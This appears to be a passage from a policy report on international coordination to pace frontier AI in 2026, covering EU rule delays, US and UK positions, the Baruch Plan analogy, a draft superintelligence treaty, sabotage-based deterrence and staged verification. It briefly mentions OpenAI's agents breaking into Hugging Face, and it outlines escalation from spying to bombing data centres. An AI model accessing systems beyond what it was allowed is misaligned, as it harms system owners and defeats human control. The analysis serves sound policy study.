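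The companies argued that without standards they would have to guess what regulators would accept, and might pay for compliance twice. This is a reasonable complaint, especially from small companies. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the change because it left people without the promised protection. A hiring system that unfairly rejects applicants does the same harm whether or not the standards are finished. The delay also favoured the companies that had prepared least.

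The Commission wanted the duties to start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or 12 months after for AI in products. It also set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in case the work ran late. The European Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, so they made those final dates the starting dates. If the Commission had been able to confirm readiness at the end of 2026, its version would have started the first duties about five months earlier. If the standards are late again, the starting dates will be the same as under the Commission's version.

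The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. The governments involved disagreed mainly about whether companies could comply yet and how much it would cost them to try. Few wanted to abolish the duties. The new dates settled the dispute but created an incentive to sell early. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company with new hiring software therefore has a good reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

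The EU postponed its rules on how companies use AI in hiring or medicine, but kept its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most to a dispute about frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not.

Europe's difficulty with standards supports Sunak's argument for gathering evidence before legislating. But Britain, which took that approach, still has no binding law on frontier models three years later. Sunak, who now advises Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that voluntary tests before release had been right for 2023 but that this "isn't enough now", according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026).

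### Trump's answer to a slowdown

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. Ingham (2026) reports in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* that Trump also said guardrails could be added. If he meant that the guardrails could come later, he was taking a position on the order of steps, and allies could have discussed with him how much later.

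Trump's other remarks left less room for discussion. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and again called concerns about it a "hoax", according to *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (The Journal, 2026). A government that thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to add a safeguard at any point, so its dispute with its allies is mainly about facts, and changing the length of a delay would not resolve it.

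Trump's concern about losing to China is separate, and allies can answer it more easily. They could help protect the American lead in exchange for some caution from the United States about how fast to extend it. Amodei proposes roughly this when he combines export controls with pacing.

Before the UN meeting, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. At the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called for cooperation on AI and other problems and argued that the UN's mission should not belong to the great powers alone, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026).

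### Burnham's compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, spoke at the UN a few hours after Trump. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would work towards a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He asked for less than the European leaders did, because standards need not be binding.

On 30 November Burnham made the request more urgent. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a tipping point, and cited a letter from AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and wrote that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

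Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. His office published the proposed guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

| Guardrail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Whether a developer must stop using a model that it cannot monitor |
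| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Whether they must report before taking a capability step or may do so afterwards |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Whether a bad result would block anything |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Which models are too dangerous to release |

Alder and Birch could both accept all four principles without settling their dispute. AISI is due to publish details of new standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, and these could fill some of the gaps. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report.

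According to the same report, some British officials have two stages in mind. The first would be technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal international agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. This puts the easy part first, as Sunak did in 2023, but Burnham has less time. He has said that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and detailed talks are unlikely to begin before the new year.

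A compact written for the models of December 2026 could be badly out of date when leaders sign it. By AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling in less than five months in February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Even if that length doubled only every five months, it would grow more than fivefold in the year between Burnham's speech and the Manchester summit.

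Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for international standards on AI development. On 4 December he backed separate principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace, and said that questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Hassabis no longer runs Google's AI work, so his backing does not commit Google to any delay.

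The White House does not seem to have answered the compact directly by early December. Britain and the United States disagree about the facts and about who should set the rules, since Trump sees no need for international guardrails. Britain may have the better evidence. The American government's counterpart to AISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But most of the developers the evidence concerns are in the United States. So far, the British timetable has only postponed the dispute.

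### What an ally can hold back

An ally with no frontier developers might wait until the United States acts, because its own rules for such developers seem pointless. This is true in one respect. If Alder and Birch are American, a European government could refuse to let its hospitals use their new model until the monitor worked, but it could not stop the developers' own engineers from using the model in California, and that use is the step in dispute.

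Allies do control some things that developers need:

| What an ally controls | What it could delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own market | Release to its companies and public | Training and internal use continue abroad |
| Chipmaking equipment and components | Growth in computing power for later models | Existing chips keep working |
| Land and electricity for data centres | New computing capacity on its territory | Developers can build elsewhere |
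| Expert testers | Its own approval of a model | Developers can do without it unless sales depend on it |

A government can get quick results by controlling access to its market. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI took it offline there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after explaining more clearly how it used personal data and adding an age check. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive quoted by ITPro, wants Britain to make transparency a condition of operating there.

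Whether blocking a model could delay a capability step depends on how much the developer would lose. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year might have a new model that would raise sales by a fifth. If a country that accounts for 3% of its revenue blocked the model for 60 days, the developer would lose about $50 million. If a group of allies that accounts for 30% did the same, it would lose about $500 million. If waiting 60 days before using the model internally would cost $5 billion, the developer would rather accept either block than wait.

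The group could instead threaten to exclude all of the developer's models for a year, which would cost it $15 billion. This might persuade the developer to wait before internal use as well, if the allies made proof of the wait a condition of sale. But the allies' own companies would also lose the models they depend on, so the developer might not believe the threat. (All these figures are invented, apart from the 60 days, which is the shortest legal wait that Amodei proposes.)

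The Netherlands has a different kind of power because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. At American urging, the Dutch government has used this power mainly to keep ASML's best machines from China, and even this causes disputes because ASML loses the sales. The National reports Dutch opposition to a new measure against China that Amodei supports. Holding machines back from chipmakers that supply American developers would be much harder because some key parts come from the United States. It would also do little to slow a training run on chips that already exist.

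Washington can also withhold access to AI models from its allies. In 2026, the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, causing a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. The think tank Chatham House considers complete independence in AI unreachable for countries other than the United States and China. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should therefore make its continued access useful to Washington and the developers, and prepare to manage without it.

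Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain an asset that most allies lack. The British government could try to regulate the use of unreleased models there, though Google's parent company is American and might move the work abroad.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada work together to deploy AI faster. This is compatible with slower frontier development if they deploy models that developers have already tested. But faster deployment could weaken their bargaining position, because a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on American models will find it harder to refuse the next American model.

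Allies would have more influence if they agreed on conditions before they needed them. So far they have more often joined arrangements designed in Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, in June 2026, after France had at first opposed it. The think tank Brookings sees this as the default outcome when allies have not built their own framework. A modest first step would be a common rule on what evidence a developer must provide before selling a new model. The rule would not need Trump's consent, and a developer might accept one demanding test covering markets that bring in 30% of its revenue more readily than a separate test in each country.

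## Agreeing on the order of steps with a rival state

Two states can fear the same disaster and still refuse to move first, because each suspects that the other wants to hold it back. The clearest precedent is the 1946 United Nations talks on the atomic bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to get rid of the bomb, but they disagreed about whether inspections or disarmament should come first.

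### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no government able to veto the punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American report behind his plan had relied on openness and cooperation instead.

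Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

| Order | What the United States risked | What the Soviet Union risked |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, then bombs | Fairly little until the last stage | Opening its territory and giving up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs |
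| Bombs, then inspections | Destroying its bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building some | Very little, as it had no bombs |

Each government had proposed an order of steps that put most of the risk on the other. The Soviets had reason to doubt that the last American step would ever come, since the United States could always say that the controls were not good enough yet. *You need to know about the Baruch plan* calls the American offer a "pinky promise". The Americans had as much reason to doubt a ban without inspectors, because the Soviet bomb project had sped up after Hiroshima. Some of the losses would also have been permanent, since neither government could have taken back what it revealed, whether technical knowledge shared by the United States or the locations of Soviet factories seen by foreign inspectors.

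A better order of steps might not have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries' interests conflicted around the world. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented his plan, the American administration had already given up any hope it had for international control. A government may therefore propose an order of steps mainly because it expects the other side to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe had much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones, so the sincerity of Gromyko's offer is harder to judge. Diplomats kept talking until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

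### How far the comparison holds

Several differences make AI harder to control than the bomb was. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies build most AI and already earn money from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states can detect a rival's nuclear test without its help, and that everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming but killed nobody. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious level at which further AI progress stops being useful. An AI power would therefore give up more by promising to stop at a fixed level.

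Other differences from 1946 also make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two sides then had more sharply opposed interests than today's great powers and knew less about each other. They wrote this in 2021, before the United States imposed its broadest restrictions on chip sales to China, so it may be less true now. A pause is also easy to reverse, because a state that stops training models and then catches its rival cheating can start again the next day.

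The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, but by Amodei's estimate it leads China in AI by only six to twelve months. It therefore has less of an advantage to give up in an agreement and less time to negotiate one.

### Slowing down behind export controls, or pausing first

Amodei would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". He would slow down at home but keep the export controls on chips. Anthropic argues that China's AI developers have world-class staff but are held back by a shortage of computing power. If so, export controls lengthen the American lead and give American developers more time to slow down safely.

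However, controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to slow down. China would presumably want the United States to lift them before it accepts limits on its own AI, while the United States would want the limits first, much like the dispute of 1946. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits it can check, but China would then have more chips if it later broke the agreement.

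Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers that the United States pause first, negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail. But the United States would lose part of its lead during the talks. If it is nine months ahead and China continues at full speed, four months of talks would leave it five months ahead. China would therefore have a reason to negotiate slowly, and the Americans could not easily tell whether it was stalling or being careful. A better version might be a three-month pause that the United States renews only if China takes some visible step in return. If China did not respond, the United States would lose at most a third of its lead.

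Nuclear testing offers one precedent against pausing before a treaty is agreed and one in favour. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it must have prepared in advance. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the three governments signed a treaty within two months. But Kennedy's promise was easier to make than a promise to pause AI research would be, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests and the United States could continue testing underground.

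### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Neither government has adopted either order. President Trump puts the American lead first. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese officials have described the American warnings about AI as fearmongering.

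Still, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

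In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the incident channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The channel would not delay any capability step, because governments would use it only after an incident.

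The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged the United States and China to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. The reported results include nothing about speed. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

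After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Chinese state media, Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control, without specifically mentioning the military. In 2024, he and President Biden had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. If the United States and China interpret the new understanding in the same way, it extends that agreement.

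Amodei ranks the agreements that might be possible with China, from a ban on narrow dangerous uses to full pacing. Each step down this list would probably require both countries to reveal more:

| Possible agreement | What each side would have to check | Closest thing by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Whether the other is secretly preparing the forbidden use | Bessent's account of the military agreement |
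| Joint testing | Results for models that the other submits | Planned exchange of testing practices |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How the other's developers use their newest models | None reported |
| Full pacing | Nearly all large-scale AI work | None reported |

Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has worsened. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the leaders met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit ended without a major breakthrough.

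Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami later in December.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. This treaty is one of the two deals Lifland would try to negotiate during a pause.

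The treaty would mainly limit the number of computing operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The treaty would also ban research into better ways of building frontier models, since that would let developers achieve more within the same limits.

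To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and agree in writing before the run could start. They would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list, and they could not take any data away. An international technical body would run the system under a council of the United States and China, each with a veto.

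The treaty's duties begin in this order:

| When | Duty |
|---|---|
| At once | Obey the limits on training and research |
| Within 120 days | Move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites, and give the technical body a list of them |
| At least every 90 days after that | Update the list |
| At least 14 days before moving any AI chips | Give notice and wait for approval |

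Both countries would take each step at the same time so that, unlike in 1946, neither would have to disarm first. But for up to 120 days, the limits would apply before anyone had a complete list of chips. Suppose one country hid 1,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would pass the limit in 29 days and reach about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by day 120, roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which anyone can already download. A country would therefore gain little by cheating in these first months alone.

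In return for inspections, the treaty also offers China access to AI chips that American export controls now deny it. Members could normally buy these chips from one another, provided the technical body tracked them. The United States could veto any sale of chipmaking equipment, so China would not necessarily get the means to make its own chips.

The most obvious objection is that the United States would lose its lead. The paper concedes this but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a shorter delay would remove most of it, has little reason to accept a treaty with such serious drawbacks.

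Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and supervise computing. The paper replies that the present course could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is good if somebody is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If not, the treaty creates a definite danger of government abuse to prevent a concentration of power that is only speculative.

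The vetoes could also weaken the limits. If the research ban failed, better algorithms would let developers train stronger models within the same limit. The technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both countries agreed to extend the change. Either country could therefore let the treaty become useless by vetoing the extension.

Time is probably the most serious problem. The November 2025 paper warns that governments need to stop before AI can do much of AI research. After that, limiting training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. A year later, METR estimated that AI had nearly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. The treaty may therefore already need more intrusive inspections than its drafters planned.

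### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, which needs no signed agreement. If one state tries to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because each state knows this, none tries. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that the major powers are already close to this situation, whether or not they want to be.

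A rival would start with spying and might then secretly damage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To make the threat less likely to cause a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities. They also want more openness, so that a state can show its data centres are serving ordinary customers.

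Deterrence avoids the main problem of 1946, because neither side has to disarm first or trust the other's promises. But it works only if each state can detect a dangerous project in time. Recursive self-improvement would probably happen through a company's internal use of its models, and outsiders can see very little of that use. A rival that struck too late might destroy a data centre but leave copies of the model elsewhere.

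Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. If each attack sets the project back two months, and the attacker needs six months to prepare the next one, the project still advances at two-thirds of its normal speed. An attacker who wanted to stop it completely would have to use more force. Bombing the data centre of a nuclear power could start a war, so a threat to do so might not be believable.

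The two sides would also disagree about when an attack was justified. A state that is behind gains from damaging the leader's research even if the research is harmless, so it has a reason to call ordinary progress a bid for dominance. Accidents could make this worse. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for deliberate sabotage and respond. The new incident channel could be very useful then.

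Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nuclear deterrence has similar faults but has still helped to prevent a major war. A threat that might fail can still deter if the attack would do enough harm to the project's owner. But a state can usually tell whether somebody has launched nuclear missiles at it, and neither side yet knows what the equivalent of a launch would be for AI.

The draft treaty lets its members use other means, including sabotage, to disrupt a forbidden project if diplomatic pressure and sanctions fail. The treaty defines a breach in advance, which makes the threat clearer. But a complete list of data centres would also be a list of targets, so a state that fears sabotage has a good reason to leave some off.

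### A staged exchange

Rivals can also divide a large agreement into small steps that they take together. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground tests, because those were hard to detect. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the SALT arms talks of the 1970s did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals but helped make possible later treaties that did more. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, similarly thinks that in trade, starting with something relatively easy "can also build more mutual trust".

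Suppose that two rival states, Larch and Rowan, want to stop training stronger models. Larch is nine months ahead. If one of them slows down honestly and the other cheats by continuing at full speed, the honest state loses

time lost = share by which it slows down × time needed to detect cheating

If they agree to stop completely now, and each would need 12 months to discover that the other was cheating, an honest Larch could lose 12 months. That is more than its whole lead. An honest Rowan could fall from nine months behind to 21. Neither should sign. They could instead proceed in stages, with better checks at each one (all these figures are invented):

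| Stage | New check | Slowdown | Time to detect cheating | Most an honest state can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange of incident reports and testing methods | None | Not needed | No time |
| 2 | Visits to an equal number of large data centres | 10% | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| 3 | Permanent inspectors in all large data centres | 25% | 3 months | 0.75 months |
| 4 | Reliable records of what the chips are doing | 50% | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
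| 5 | Surprise inspections anywhere | 100% | 1 month | 1 month |

Each state moves to the next stage only after confirming that the other has kept to the present one, and returns to full speed if it finds a breach. Larch therefore never risks more than a month of its nine-month lead, and Rowan never risks falling more than ten months behind. A state that cheats also gains very little, since breaking the agreement at the second stage would put it only about 18 days ahead and end the rest of the deal.

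This partly avoids the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko, since every stage after the first includes both an inspection and a restriction. Neither state has to open all its sites while the other gives up nothing, or stop all its work before inspectors arrive. If one state is insincere, the other finds out early, before it has given up much.

But the table counts only lost time. A state that reveals where its data centres are cannot take the information back, so it may need equally valuable information in return at the same stage. The calculation also assumes that every month of progress is worth about the same. If Larch were close to recursive self-improvement, a single month could decide the race, and Rowan should not accept the fifth stage without much faster detection.

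The stages also take a long time. If each lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating, the states need 10.5 months from the start of the second stage to the complete stop. For the first six months, AI would still advance at 90% of its normal speed. Larch and Rowan could shorten this period by preparing the inspections for later stages while earlier stages are still running. For example, inspectors can learn their way around a data centre before either state has agreed to slow down.
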